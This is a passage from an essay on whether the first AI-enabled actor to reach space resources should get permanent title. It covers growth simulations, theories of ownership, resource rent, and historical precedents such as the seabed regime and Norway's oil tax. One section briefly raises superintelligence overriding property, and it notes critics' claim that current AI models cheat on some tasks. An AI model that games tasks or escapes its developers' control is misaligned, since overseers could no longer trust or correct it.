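Copying makes λₓ negative, so the gap in quality tends to close. If better AI helps its owner build still better AI, λₓ can be positive. β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how much an improvement in AI quality widens its use. The lead grows if λₓ + λ_z is above zero, or if βρ is greater than λₓλ_z.

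Suppose both λ terms are −0.2, so that each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. The product of the λ terms is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01, which is below 0.04, and the leader loses its advantage. If they are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09, which is above 0.04, and the lead grows indefinitely, even though AI never improves itself and the follower keeps copying. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes a possible real case, in which closed labs pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users.

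Hardware shortages can slow this process, but they can also protect the leader. If the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, it can use more AI, learn more from that use and earn still more, while the follower can't afford to keep up.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months and with either fast or slow investment. He drew most of the other values at random from wide ranges. On average across these settings, the results were as follows:

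- In about 21 per cent of runs, the blocs converged.
- In 28 per cent, the gap was of the widening kind but did not reach a hundredfold difference in income within 20 years. The leader was typically only about 30 per cent richer by then.
- In 51 per cent, the leader became at least a hundred times richer.

A longer head start had little effect on whether the blocs converged, but it made extreme gaps more common. With fast investment, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46 per cent with a three-month head start to 62 per cent with a two-year head start.

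The 51 per cent is the share of Sytsma's simulation runs that reached a hundredfold gap, not an estimate of how likely economic dominance is. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five in eight runs assumed that AI progress feeds on itself. About 78 per cent of those runs (1,942 of roughly 2,500) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the rest (82 of roughly 1,500). Nearly all of those 82 depended on reinvestment in hardware. Someone who doubts that AI progress will be self-reinforcing can therefore accept the model and still expect most leads to stay modest.

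Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. Under *full-stack denial*, the follower tries to slow the leader's research and hardware supply. Under *ecosystem containment*, it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. For runs that reached a hundredfold gap by year 20 without a response, the table gives the percentage in which each response prevented that gap.

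| Response | AI progress feeds on itself | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

When progress was self-reinforcing, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower acted early, but only 12 per cent of the time if it acted at a fivefold gap. Delay mattered less for strong denial when progress was not self-reinforcing. In a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma says that weak early action beats strong late action, and that a policy that works at a twofold gap may fail at a fivefold or tenfold gap. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it, though the fastest cases took only three years.

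These responses are closer to export controls than to limits on appropriation, and the model does not include unowned resources. The model gives governments a general reason to act early on claims in space, but no estimate of what a cap or a charge would achieve.

Sytsma acknowledges other limits. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and stays under its operators' control. It leaves out alliances, third countries and trade between the blocs, and it holds the strength of each feedback constant. He notes that if followers tried harder as they fell further behind, the gap might grow very large but not without limit. He does not claim that such a gap would be permanent, or that it would bring political power. The American economy is already more than ten times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's nuclear weapons stop the United States from dictating to it. Much better technology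 might remove that protection, but we can't use a growth model to predict when.

### Whether property would survive at all

Both models assume that people will still own property. A more radical objection is that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would make the dispute over ownership irrelevant. Property rights are records that states uphold by force. The Aztecs' wealth did not protect them from the Spanish, and a deed to a galaxy would offer no more protection against a system stronger than any state. Several such systems might respect one another's claims without respecting ours. Even a benevolent one would have little reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took charge.

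The blogger Scott Alexander also thinks permanent ownership by a few people is unlikely, but he takes the possibility more seriously. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he describes it as a "tiny shoreline of possibilities" between human extinction and abundance for everyone. He thinks people would be fine even in that case. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, so Alexander jokes that the worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. As with the kind master, a republican would object to depending on Amodei's generosity, however much he gave.

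The main reply to the radical objection is that AI may remain under control in roughly the way its developers now intend. Systems would serve their users, obey the law and defer to a company board or a government. Anyone trying to change the systems' instructions secretly would have to get past engineers, shareholders and officials. If nobody succeeded, today's economy could grow much richer with its property law intact. Critics answer that current models already cheat on some tasks, and that a whole company might turn its AI to its own advantage even if its chief executive could not do so alone.

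Neither side has evidence that settles this. But the collapse of property rights would not help defenders of first possession, because the first arrival would lose its title along with any limit on it. Both the title and the limit depend on a legal order that can make powerful actors comply. If that order is in danger, keeping AI under control is more urgent than dividing the asteroids.

### What would settle the question

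The most useful measurement would compare how far followers lag with how long production takes to double. World output has recently taken about 30 years to double, and at that rate a lag of three or four months hardly matters. If machines could double their number every month, the same lag would leave the leader with 8 to 16 times as much equipment as its followers. The speed at which robots and factories reproduce is therefore more informative than scores on AI tests.

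How far rivals lag behind a company after it automates its own research would be evidence of whether progress is self-reinforcing. If the lag grew from months to years, Sytsma's more dangerous case would look likely. If it stayed short or shrank, copying would be offsetting any self-reinforcing progress. The change from three to four months in Epoch AI's averages is too small to support either conclusion. Other useful evidence would be whether the leader's share of new chips and power stations was rising, and whether governments were blocking sales that their own companies wanted to make.

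In space, an early lead is more likely to be permanent if latecomers can no longer find useful orbits and sites after the first large claim. SpaceX's network could be an early test, since Amazon predicted that it would crowd others out. But some of this evidence may come too late to act on. Governments could make agreements in advance that take effect when doubling times or market shares reach set thresholds.

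### If leads prove temporary

Some arguments for limits don't depend on the lead being permanent. Steiner's company would owe 1,000 for its site whether rivals arrived in three years or three hundred. Cohen's complaint that the first claimant takes gains others could have shared would hold even if the lead were temporary, and so would the settlers' claim to water.

A short lead strengthens the argument from the remote discovery, because a permanent title would then keep rivals out for nearly as long as it existed. It also weakens one argument against equal shares, since Kogelmann and Ogden's two-period result depends partly on a persistent advantage.

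If an early lead would not last, the argument from domination would be weakened the most, because customers could turn to new competitors unless permanent titles had already left those competitors without energy and materials. Expiring titles, or sites that governments reserve for later arrivals, would address this danger better than a limit on how fast a successful company may grow.

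## Does the value come from the resource or from its developer?

Whether a first arrival deserves a permanent title also depends on how much of the resource's value it created. Many libertarians think it created all of it. They argue that an asteroid was worth nothing until someone learned to use it, so the finder adds to the world's wealth and takes nothing from others. If they are right, a fund like Steiner's would collect value that the claimant created.

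### Discovery as creation

The economist Israel Kirzner held that discoverers own what they discover, a view he derived from an idea about production. His *Producer, Entrepreneur, and the Right to Property* (1973) contrasts two views of how things are produced. On the first, a product grows out of the labour, land and machines that go into it, as fruit grows on a tree, and belongs to whoever owns them. On the second, the product exists only because an entrepreneur saw that these inputs could be combined and decided to combine them. The entrepreneur is then the sole producer of the whole product, even after paying full price for every input and owning none of them beforehand. Kirzner did not choose between the two views, and he thought Locke had combined or possibly confused them. But he found Locke's claim about labour-mixing easier to understand on the second view, since someone who ploughs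 wild land has seized an opportunity that nobody else had taken.

His later *finders-keepers rule*, which Mercatus Center's *Discovery, Capitalism, and Distributive Justice* quotes, puts this in terms of unowned objects, which go to the first person to discover their potential and take possession. According to a review from FEE, an American free-market foundation, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Before anyone noticed the opportunity, it did not exist in any economically significant sense.
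2. The discoverer used up no resources in noticing it, and so created it out of nothing.
3. Whoever brings something into existence is entitled to it.
4. So the discoverer is entitled to the opportunity.

The argument is more convincing for the opportunity than for the asteroid, which existed all along. Sazonov tries to make it work for both. He uses the term *brute object* for something that nobody yet sees as useful. It becomes a *resource* when at least one person knows how to reach it and sees it as a means to some end. In his example, Jane is the first to notice that a stump in a forest would make a good seat. Bill sees her sitting on it and wants to sit there too. If Jane keeps him off, she denies him only an opportunity that he got from watching her.

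This is less plausible for asteroids, because people have known for decades that some contain valuable metals but lack an affordable way to get there. A rival that already knows how to make the trip and needs only a few more years to build its machines did not get the idea from whoever arrives first.

In *Critique of the entrepreneurial theory of ownership*, Morozov (2026) objects that Sazonov understands "use" too narrowly. Sazonov does not count breathing, for example, because people do it without thinking. Replying in *A brief note on Critique of the Entrepreneurial Theory of Ownership*, Sazonov (2026) doubts that anyone has a right to interact with things unconsciously. Taken literally, this reply might let a company claim the air in a valley whose inhabitants had breathed it all their lives.

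Sazonov also denies that the theory needs a Lockean proviso, because he thinks scarcity comes from ignorance. He imagines hunter-gatherers who starve on fertile land because they do not know how to farm. He argues that people will likewise keep finding uses for new objects, and that turning the whole solar system into resources would take many millennia. But he concedes that if resources were a fixed stock that everyone already knew about, nobody could acquire them unilaterally. The few sites near the Moon's south pole with both sunlight and ice nearly fit that description. And if machines doubled in number every year, turning the solar system into resources might take decades instead of millennia.

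### Supplying only the earlier date

The economist Paul Samuelson raised a different difficulty. After a crop fails, a speculator who buys grain pushes up its price, so people eat less now and have more left for later. This is useful, but a speculator who buys only seconds before rivals would have may make a fortune while saving society from just a few seconds of unwise consumption.

Kirzner answered that Samuelson was judging the speculator by a standard meant for workers and machines, whose reward is supposed to match what they add to output. A finders-keepers rule rewards whoever seizes the opportunity first, even if others would have seized it moments later. He acknowledged that someone might reject the rule for that reason.

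Suppose a mining site will yield a surplus of 9 a year indefinitely, which is worth 180 today at an interest rate of 5 per cent. If a rival would otherwise have opened the site later, the finder has added only the surplus from the years in between.

| When a rival would have opened the site | Value the finder added | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years later | 25 | 14% |
| 10 years later | 69 | 39% |
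| 30 years later | 138 | 77% |

A permanent title gives the finder all 180 in every case. A defender of Kirzner could say that nobody knows when the rival would have arrived, and that the rival was searching partly because the whole prize was on offer. If finders received much less, fewer companies would search and the discovery might come later. This is a good reason to reward finders generously when the delay is uncertain, but it does not justify giving them the full value permanently. Such a large prize for arriving a day early could also lead several companies to spend heavily just to beat one another.

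Sazonov considers an extreme case in which a pile of gold falls from the sky in front of Jane and Bill. Both see its value, but Jane grabs it a split second sooner, so his theory gives it all to her. He admits that many readers would find this unfair, but answers that he designed the theory for real life, where people have to look for resources and may fail to find them. That is a reasonable defence of a company that surveys a thousand unpromising asteroids to find one worth mining, but a poor one for a company that picks a well-known site from a public catalogue and gets there first.

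Such a company may still have invented something valuable, perhaps a much cheaper mining machine. Like Nozick's medical researcher, it could keep the invention or sell it on its own terms. But inventing the machine does not show that the company should also own every site where the machine would be useful.

### Who keeps the surplus from a site

*Resource rent* is the part of a product's value that comes from the natural resource and remains after labour and capital are paid. Suppose a site yields output worth 10 to buyers. The machines cost 8, including wages, fuel and the ordinary return investors require, which leaves 2. If AI then cuts that cost to 1, the remainder rises to 9.

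Who gets the surplus of 9 depends on how scarce sites are. If there are too few to meet demand, the price stays at 10 and the site's holder keeps the 9. If sites are plentiful and anyone can buy the cheap machines, companies open more sites and undercut one another until the price falls to about 1, and the 9 goes to buyers.

At first, an AI-enabled actor may be the only one with the cheap machines. Rivals whose machines still cost 8 would pay at most 2 for a scarce site, so the other 7 of the actor's gain of 9 comes from its better technology. Once rivals have the same machines, they would bid up to 9 for the bare site.

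| Who has the cheap machines | Sites | Due to the site | Due to better machines | Passed to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Scarce | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Everyone | Scarce | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| One company | Plentiful | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Everyone | Plentiful | 0 | 0 | 9 |

In the third row, the company has to sell at just under 8, because rivals can open their own sites at that cost.

The developer contributes most while nobody else has the technology. As others acquire it, the same surplus comes to depend on who holds the site, so the tax in Steiner's scheme would rise once many bidders had the cheap machines.

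Sites can also differ in quality. If nearby asteroids cost 1 to mine and distant ones cost 4, and buyers need metal from both, the price will be 4. Each nearby site then earns a rent of 3, even if there are millions of distant asteroids.

Law can also make sites scarce. If one company owned every reachable asteroid, it could keep the price at 10 even after all its rivals had cheap machines, and take the 9 that buyers would otherwise have received. The company gets that gain by keeping others out, not through discovery. Sazonov requires owners to put their resources on a fair and efficient market, so that others can offer to buy them for better uses, and he accepts extensive taxation and regulation where such a market needs them. So even his version of finders-keepers could support a limit on this company.

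### Who receives the income when AI does the work

The total rent in the economy depends on which inputs stay scarce once AI can do most labour. Economists have built several models of this with different assumptions.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computing power, or *compute*, is finite at any moment but grows without limit. With enough compute, AI can do any job. In the simplest case, output approaches

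Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the available compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A converts compute into output. A worker whose job would take 20 dollars of compute a day earns 20 dollars a day, however rich the economy becomes. Since Q keeps growing and H does not, labour's share of income, H/(Q + H), falls towards zero and nearly everything goes to the owners of compute.

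Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, since some workers could always leave the AI economy and produce things the old way. But this argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the economy also needs land or energy, the workers who leave must compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both, and he suggests that society could treat compute as a public resource, like land.

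Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also conclude that labour's share of income falls to zero. In their model, AI software can run on whatever hardware is available, so the scarce input is physical capital such as computers and robots. Physical capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent, while the software's share falls to zero. Hardware is scarce, but its supply is not fixed because people can build more. The model leaves out land and energy.

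*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) treats labour as the fixed factor, whether people or machines do it, so automating a task adds no labour but redirects the worker's pay to whoever owns the AI. People who are richer when the technology arrives capture more of this income. Their share can range from one proportional to their wealth to nearly all of the income.

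None of these three models gives much of a role to natural resources. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, includes a good in fixed supply, such as land, alongside goods that machines make ever more cheaply. The total rent on the fixed good is

R = (β/γ)(M − E)

where M is the economy's stock of other resources and E is how much of it goes into automated goods. The ratio β/γ compares how strongly people want the fixed good with how strongly they want to use what remains of M directly. Suppose the ratio is 1 and M is 100. If E is 40, the rent is 60. If automation cuts E to 20, the rent rises to 80. But if low prices lead people to buy so much more that E rises to 60, the rent falls to 40. Cheap production therefore raises rents only if people end up spending less on what it produces.

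Song also shows that a fixed supply does not guarantee a lasting rent. In one simulation, better technology kept increasing what a fixed stock of compute could produce, and the rent on it fell from 64 to almost nothing. In another, compute set a strict limit on output, and its rent rose from 446 to 607. Similarly, the number of asteroids may be fixed, but they will earn little rent if people never need more than a small fraction of them.

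Who owns the fixed good also matters. Suppose one person has 80 per cent of the purchasing power and 20 per cent of the land, and another has the reverse. If β and γ are equal, each ends up using half the land. Dividing ownership of the land equally would raise the first person's share of land use to 65 per cent. An equal division of space resources is unlikely to increase the share of those with the most purchasing power in this way, because the companies with the most purchasing power would probably also hold most of the sites.

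The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz had earlier studied what happens when land becomes the main constraint. *Korinek & Stiglitz*, a page on a website in the tradition of Henry George, reports that they found real wages fall and the owners of land and other things nobody can reproduce collect all the rents.

These models describe possible economies, and their results depend heavily on what they treat as scarce. The best evidence about the present is Trammell and Patel's estimate, reported by Growiec and colleagues, that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income. This share has historically been fairly flat, and Trammell and Patel think it may take a long time to rise substantially, which is a reason not to expect enormous rents soon. But people and machines are still expensive, and in the mining example the site's share rose from 2 out of 10 to 9 out of 10 once everyone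 had cheap machines. We can therefore infer little from the current figure about an economy in which AI does most of the work and good sites are scarce.

### Charging rent or charging profit

The value comes from the developer, as the libertarian claims, when good sites are plentiful and open to others, or when the surplus comes from technology that only the claimant has. It comes from the resource when good sites are scarce and others could work them equally well.

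A charge on rent takes only the value that comes from the resource, while a charge on profit also takes some of the value the developer adds. When one company has the cheap machines and sites are scarce, a full rent charge takes 2 of the company's 9 in profit and leaves it the 7 earned by its invention. A 50 per cent profit charge takes 4.5, of which 3.5 comes from the invention. If sites are plentiful, the rent charge takes nothing, but the profit charge still takes 3.5. A libertarian who thinks bare asteroids are worthless should therefore expect to pay little under a rent charge, because if that view is right, nobody would bid for one.

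Korinek and Lockwood (2026) list two relevant principles of taxation in today's economy: taxing rents from fixed factors, and taxing unusually high returns on capital but not the normal return. The usual reason for taxing land rent is that owners cannot respond by producing less land. This is true of known sites, but if a charge took all the rent from newly discovered sites, nobody would have a reason to search for them. A government could exempt the finder for a time. With a ten-year exemption, the finder in the earlier example would keep 69 of the 180. That equals the value the finder added if a rival would have arrived ten years later.

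Both charges are hard to administer. Trammell and Patel note that the value of land can be difficult to separate from the value of improvements to it. Profit is easier to disguise, because an AI company could charge its own mine so much for software that the mine appeared to make no profit. Growiec and colleagues warn that the owners of AI software could manipulate its price to avoid tax. An open auction for the bare site would be much harder to distort this way.

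A rent charge might still raise too little to support people who had lost their wages. If nearly all income goes to the owners of computers and robots, as Growiec and colleagues expect, governments would have to tax capital or give everyone a share in it. A right-libertarian could accept the rent charge because nobody made the sites, but would have much stronger grounds to reject a tax on robots, which people built.

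## What past limits on claims did to investment

Even a charge that took only rent would do harm if it frightened investors away from space. Zitelmann (2026), in *What history can teach us about the future of property rights*, thinks the lack of property rights is one reason people have done so little in space since the Moon landings. He proposes that whoever reaches an asteroid and starts mining it should be able to own it and sell shares in it. But he also quotes the economist Hernando de Soto on the squatters of the American West, who ploughed fields, built homes and traded land long before any government gave them a title. This example counts against his argument because the squatters, though they expected to keep the land, invested without legally owning it.

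### Small claims on the American frontier

The Homestead Act of 1862 offered 160 acres of public land to almost any adult citizen or head of a family. Claimants paid about $18 in fees and had to live on the land and farm it for five years, or could buy it after six months for $1.25 an acre. About 1.6 million claimants gained title to some 270 million acres, roughly a tenth of the country. The 160-acre cap and the residence condition did not stop people from developing the land.

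But the cap restricted only what people could get for almost nothing. Anyone who wanted a larger farm could buy more land, often from a railway company. Cattle and timber companies evaded the cap by paying people to file claims and hand over the land. An AI-enabled actor could do the same with subsidiaries, so a cap in space would have to count everything under common control. The frontier also differed from an unowned asteroid because the United States had taken much of it from Native peoples.

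The size of the cap mattered too. A family could live off 160 acres in Iowa but often not on the dry plains further west, and Congress raised the limit to 320 acres for some dry land in 1909 and to 640 for grazing land in 1916. Zeynep Hansen and Gary Libecap's *Small Farms, Externalities, and the Dust Bowl of the 1930s* (2004) found that small farms ploughed more of their land and did less to prevent wind erosion, partly because much of the benefit would have gone to their neighbours. A cap on the size of each site can therefore do damage that a cap on a claimant's total share would not.

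The mining law of 1872 limited a claim on a vein of ore to 1,500 feet along the vein and 600 feet across it, which is about 20 acres. The miner had to find a valuable mineral and do $100 worth of work a year, and could then buy the land for $5 an acre or less. Mining flourished under this law, but its success is poor evidence about strict limits, because a company could hold any number of claims and paid the government no royalty.

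### What the race to claim used up

The economists Terry Anderson and Peter J. Hill argued in *The Race for Property Rights* (1990) that the race for free land on the frontier used up much of the land's value. People had to settle early to beat their rivals, often years before farming there could be profitable.

Suppose a farm will be worth 200 once a railway opens, and a family that settles there before then loses 20 a year. If the interest rate is 5 per cent, a family that arrives eight years early will have lost 191 by the time the railway opens, including interest, so its net gain from land worth 200 is only 9. If the government had auctioned the land when the railway opened, nobody would have needed to come early, and the public would have received most of the 200.

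The residence condition made this waste worse, because a claimant could not just register the land and wait. Rothbard's requirement of actual use would have a similar effect on asteroids. The economist Douglas Allen (1991) defended the policy in *Homesteading and Property Rights*. He argued that the government wanted settlers to come early because their presence secured territory that others contested. On that view, some of the apparent waste helped the United States control the land, which benefited the country but not the people it displaced. A government that wanted a foothold on the Moon might reason the same way.

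The economist Robin Hanson found the same kind of waste in a model of interstellar expansion, *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Colonists travel between places with usable resources, choosing at each stop how long to stay, how many new ships to launch and how fast to send them. Whatever most colonists want, the frontier soon consists of those who got there fastest. They burn resources to reach the next stop sooner, even if those resources would have been worth far more to somebody who kept them. This theoretical result assumes many competing colonists and no authority that could protect a slower claimant's share.

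A race destroys less value when one competitor is far ahead. If one settler lost only 2 a year instead of 20, he could arrive just before the others and still keep about 181 of the 200. An AI-enabled actor with a long lead might waste little and keep nearly everything. A long lead therefore weakens the argument from waste and strengthens the argument from domination.

### The seabed under two sets of rules

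The closest precedent for the Moon Agreement is the deep seabed beyond national waters, which is also legally the common heritage of mankind. The main resource there is nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority to explore or mine a site. The contract gives it the exclusive right to do so, but it owns the minerals only after bringing them up.

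The original terms were demanding. An applicant had to survey an area big enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then kept one part for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Governments rewrote many of the other terms in the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS*.

| Subject | Terms of 1982 | Terms since 1994 |
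|---|---|---|
| Reserved sites | Half of each area | Unchanged |
| Largest holding for one state | 2% of the unreserved seabed, with a further local limit | Unchanged |
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise on request | The Enterprise buys it on the open market or through joint ventures |
| Total output | Limited | No limit |
| Annual fee | $1 million from the start of the contract | Payable only once commercial production begins |
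| Main charge | 5% of the metal's value, rising to 12%, or a lower rate plus a share of profit | Within the range that mines on land pay |

The old profit share could be steep. Suppose a mine cost 1,000 to develop, has recovered that cost and earns net proceeds of 300 a year. The Authority would have taken 40 per cent of the first 100, 50 per cent of the second and 70 per cent of the third. That makes 160 a year, plus a charge of up to 4 per cent of the metal's value.

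The United States refused to sign UNCLOS in 1982 and has never joined, and people still dispute whether the 1994 changes addressed its concerns. UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Amendment* argues that they resolved every objection President Reagan raised. On the same website, *The 1994 Agreement did not resolve serious problems with UNCLOS* counters that the Authority can still use mining revenue to compensate developing countries whose own mines are hurt by seabed mining. The agreement does provide for such a fund.

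Companies and governments did sign exploration contracts under the revised terms. The first contracts date from 2001, and 31 were in force in January 2026, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026). Seven of the 19 contracts for nodules cover reserved sites. But all six contractors who signed in 2001 were seeking a third extension this year, and nobody has begun commercial deep-sea mining anywhere, as Mother Jones' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026) noted in November.

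The Authority has never finished its mining code, so no company knows what it would pay or what environmental rules it would face. A critic of common heritage could cite the seabed as proof that limits stop development, but the unfinished code is another possible explanation. The 1994 agreement lets a state demand that the Authority complete the code within two years. Nauru did so in 2021, and the deadline passed in 2023. Ocean Mining Intel's *The Council of the International Seabed Authority Advances Negotiations* reports that the council discussed 29 of 32 outstanding issues in March 2026. The annual meeting of the Authority's 172 members ended that summer without agreement. Swissinfo's *Tiefseebergbau* reports that more than 45 states now want a moratorium until scientists understand the effects on marine life.

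Investors have therefore faced unsettled terms for three decades, which may deter them more than a known charge would. They have also had practical problems. Rough seas damaged a Chinese collector vehicle before its planned test in 2025, and the parent company of a British contractor went bankrupt.

### American licences outside the Authority

American law provides a partial test of the effect of the Authority's limits, because it has long given companies a way around them. A 1980 statute lets the United States license its own citizens and companies to mine the international seabed. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs the scheme and has had rules for exploration since 1981 and for commercial mining since 1989. Nobody has mined commercially under those rules either, so the Authority's limits cannot fully explain the lack of commercial mining.

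A defender of property rights could answer that an American licence was never secure, since it did not oblige a Chinese or Belgian company to keep away. Lockheed Martin, which held two such licences, urged the Senate in 2012 to approve joining the convention for a similar reason. It wanted rights that other countries would recognise, even if that meant accepting the Authority's limits.

The Trump administration has tried to make the American route more attractive. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to speed up permits, and since January 2026 companies have been able to apply for exploration and mining together. The day after this change, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary for 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific. According to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), part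 of this area overlaps with sites that the company's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga already hold under contracts with the Authority. Three other companies have applied for exploration licences.

Some investors evidently prefer a government that will decide soon. The Metals Company's shares rose 13 per cent on 9 November, when it announced that NOAA expected to rule on its application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). That ruling will decide only whether the application goes on to environmental review, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). NOAA would then have to publish draft and final environmental statements before deciding on the permit, a process the company expects to end by March 2027, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory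 win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. The company is also still working on its commercial collection system and has yet to secure plants to process the metal, the PJ Media article reported. Conservation groups are already suing over NOAA's handling of an exploration application from the same company, as the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) announced.

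In November the United States also auctioned exploration leases in its own waters off American Samoa, where the common-heritage rules do not apply. The only bidder, Wetstone, paid the minimum price of $6 million for leases on more than 31 million acres, according to Common Dreams' *Defying Judge and Risking 'Irreversible' Biodiversity Loss*. If the common-heritage rules were the main thing holding the industry back, we would expect more competition where they do not apply. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the leases do not allow mining without further approval, and three days before the sale a federal judge had found the government's environmental review unlawful.

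### Filing for orbits

Scholars who propose rules for space mining mostly copy the seabed regime or the first-come system for satellites, as Hasin observes in *Developing a Global Order for Space Resources*. Under the satellite system, a government files its plans with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and later filers must avoid interfering with earlier ones. A filing lapses if no satellite is in service within seven years.

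Filing costs little compared with building a satellite, so governments file for far more than anyone will launch. In 1988 Tonga filed for 16 positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. After other operators objected, Tonga ended up with six, which it tried to rent out for about $2 million a year each. Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021. *One million (paper) satellites* (Andrew Falle and colleagues, 2023) counted filings for over a million satellites between 2017 and 2022.

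In 2019 the ITU's members agreed on stricter deadlines for large constellations. An operator must have a tenth of its satellites in orbit within nine years of a government filing on its behalf, half within twelve years and all of them within fourteen, or the ITU reduces the filing to match what the operator has launched. The FCC set similar deadlines for SpaceX. Companies have launched thousands of satellites since 2019, so the deadlines have not stopped investment. Speculative filing has also continued, because operators don't face the first of the ITU's new deadlines until nine years after the filing.

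Since 1988 the ITU has also reserved at least one geostationary position for every member state, with a block of frequencies for serving that state's territory. Many of these allotments have never been used. Meanwhile, commercial operators built a large industry in the frequencies that remained open to first-come filing. The reserve has left frequencies idle, but nobody can say how much use was lost as a result, since many poor countries lacked the money or the customers for a satellite.

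The reserved seabed sites attracted more interest, partly because developing countries could bring in foreign partners. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, got its Nauru and Tonga sites this way. The reserve kept those sites from the first applicants, but the firm may end up with much of the profit. Li (2023), in *An Analysis of the Channels for Accessing Economic Benefits*, notes that reserved sites help latecomers only if the reservation lasts long enough and gives them priority. A government could let a country lease out its reserved site for a limited term so that the site does not lie idle.

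### How much a permanent title adds

In several of these cases, investors had secure use of a resource without owning it. Oil companies in Norway hold fixed-term production licences and own the oil they extract, while the state owns what is still in the ground. American miners can still dig under the 1872 mining law, but since 1994 Congress has blocked new applications to buy the land. Miners keep their exclusive right to the minerals by paying an annual fee, and companies have kept opening mines on those terms.

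To see why, suppose a mine costs 100 to build and then earns 10 a year, with interest at 5 per cent.

| Length of the right | Present value of the income | Share of a permanent title's value |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 104 | 52% |
| 30 years | 154 | 77% |
| 50 years | 183 | 91% |
| Permanent | 200 | 100% |

A 15-year right is barely enough to justify building the mine, while a 50-year right is worth nearly as much as ownership. The later years would matter even less at higher interest rates, but more if the mine's income grew quickly, as it might if AI were rapidly expanding the economy. A miner whose right is about to expire also has a reason to dig too fast and neglect the equipment, so expiring rights need rules for renewal or for selling improvements to the next holder.

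### Norway's 78 per cent

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent, made up of an ordinary company tax of 22 per cent and a special tax that takes another 56. Even so, the industry invested more than 200 billion kroner, or about $20 billion, in 2024 and again in 2025. The government has put its petroleum income into a fund now worth around $2 trillion.

The tax leaves companies a reason to invest because the state bears nearly the same share of the costs as it takes of the income. Suppose a company spends 100 on a field that brings in 150. Deductions return 78 of the cost, and the state takes 117 of the income. The company has put in 22 and received 33, so it earns 50 per cent on its own money, as it would have without the tax. In practice, it has to wait several years for some of the deductions. If the state had taken 78 per cent of the income and allowed no deductions, the company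 would have spent 100 to receive 33, and nobody would have developed the field.

Norway had other advantages. Its fields were large and close to European buyers, and the state owns two thirds of Equinor, the biggest producer. Tax rates did affect some investment decisions. In 2020, after the pandemic had cut oil prices, parliament offered temporary tax relief for projects that companies submitted by the end of 2022. Companies rushed to meet the deadline, and some of the recent investment comes from those projects. A similar tax on asteroid mining would also require a treasury willing to pay most of the cost of failed missions.

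### When the terms change after the investment

Zitelmann's imagined asteroid company loses its investors because other countries claim a share after it succeeds. Norway did something similar in 1975. After oil prices had roughly quadrupled, it introduced the special tax and applied it to fields that companies had already found under easier terms. The companies protested but stayed, so a later claim does not always end investment. However, these companies were still earning more than they had expected when they first drilled.

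Britain's recent experience is more worrying for supporters of such claims. In 2022 its government added a windfall levy to the tax on North Sea profits, and has since raised it twice, bringing the total rate to 78 per cent in November 2024. Norway charges the same rate, but several companies cut their investment in Britain. The American company Apache said it would stop producing there by the end of 2029, blaming the levy and the cost of new emissions rules. Britain's remaining fields are older and smaller than Norway's, so the repeated tax changes are probably only part of the reason.

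The 1994 seabed agreement protects miners against this risk by letting the Authority apply a revised system of charges to an existing contract only if the contractor chooses it. The same promise in space could be expensive for everyone else. If an AI-enabled actor signed contracts for all the best sites while rivals were far behind and bids were low, it could keep paying low charges long after the sites became valuable.

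Governments could avoid this by fixing a formula in advance instead of an amount. Norway's tax takes 78% of a company's profit, so the amount rises with profit without any new law. A charge on a site could similarly follow its market value, with the dates and method of each reassessment written into the original contract. Investors would not know exactly what they would pay, but they would know how it depended on their success and could decide whether to build on those terms.

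## Who may make and enforce the rule

Some body would have to write such a contract, reassess the site's value on the agreed dates and make the company pay. To stop a company from claiming more than 20 per cent of the asteroids, that body would need to be stronger than the company and any government that protected it. Libertarians can object that this remedy is as dangerous as the problem. On Pettit's account too, the body would dominate everyone who did not share control of it.

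### What could go wrong with an enforcer

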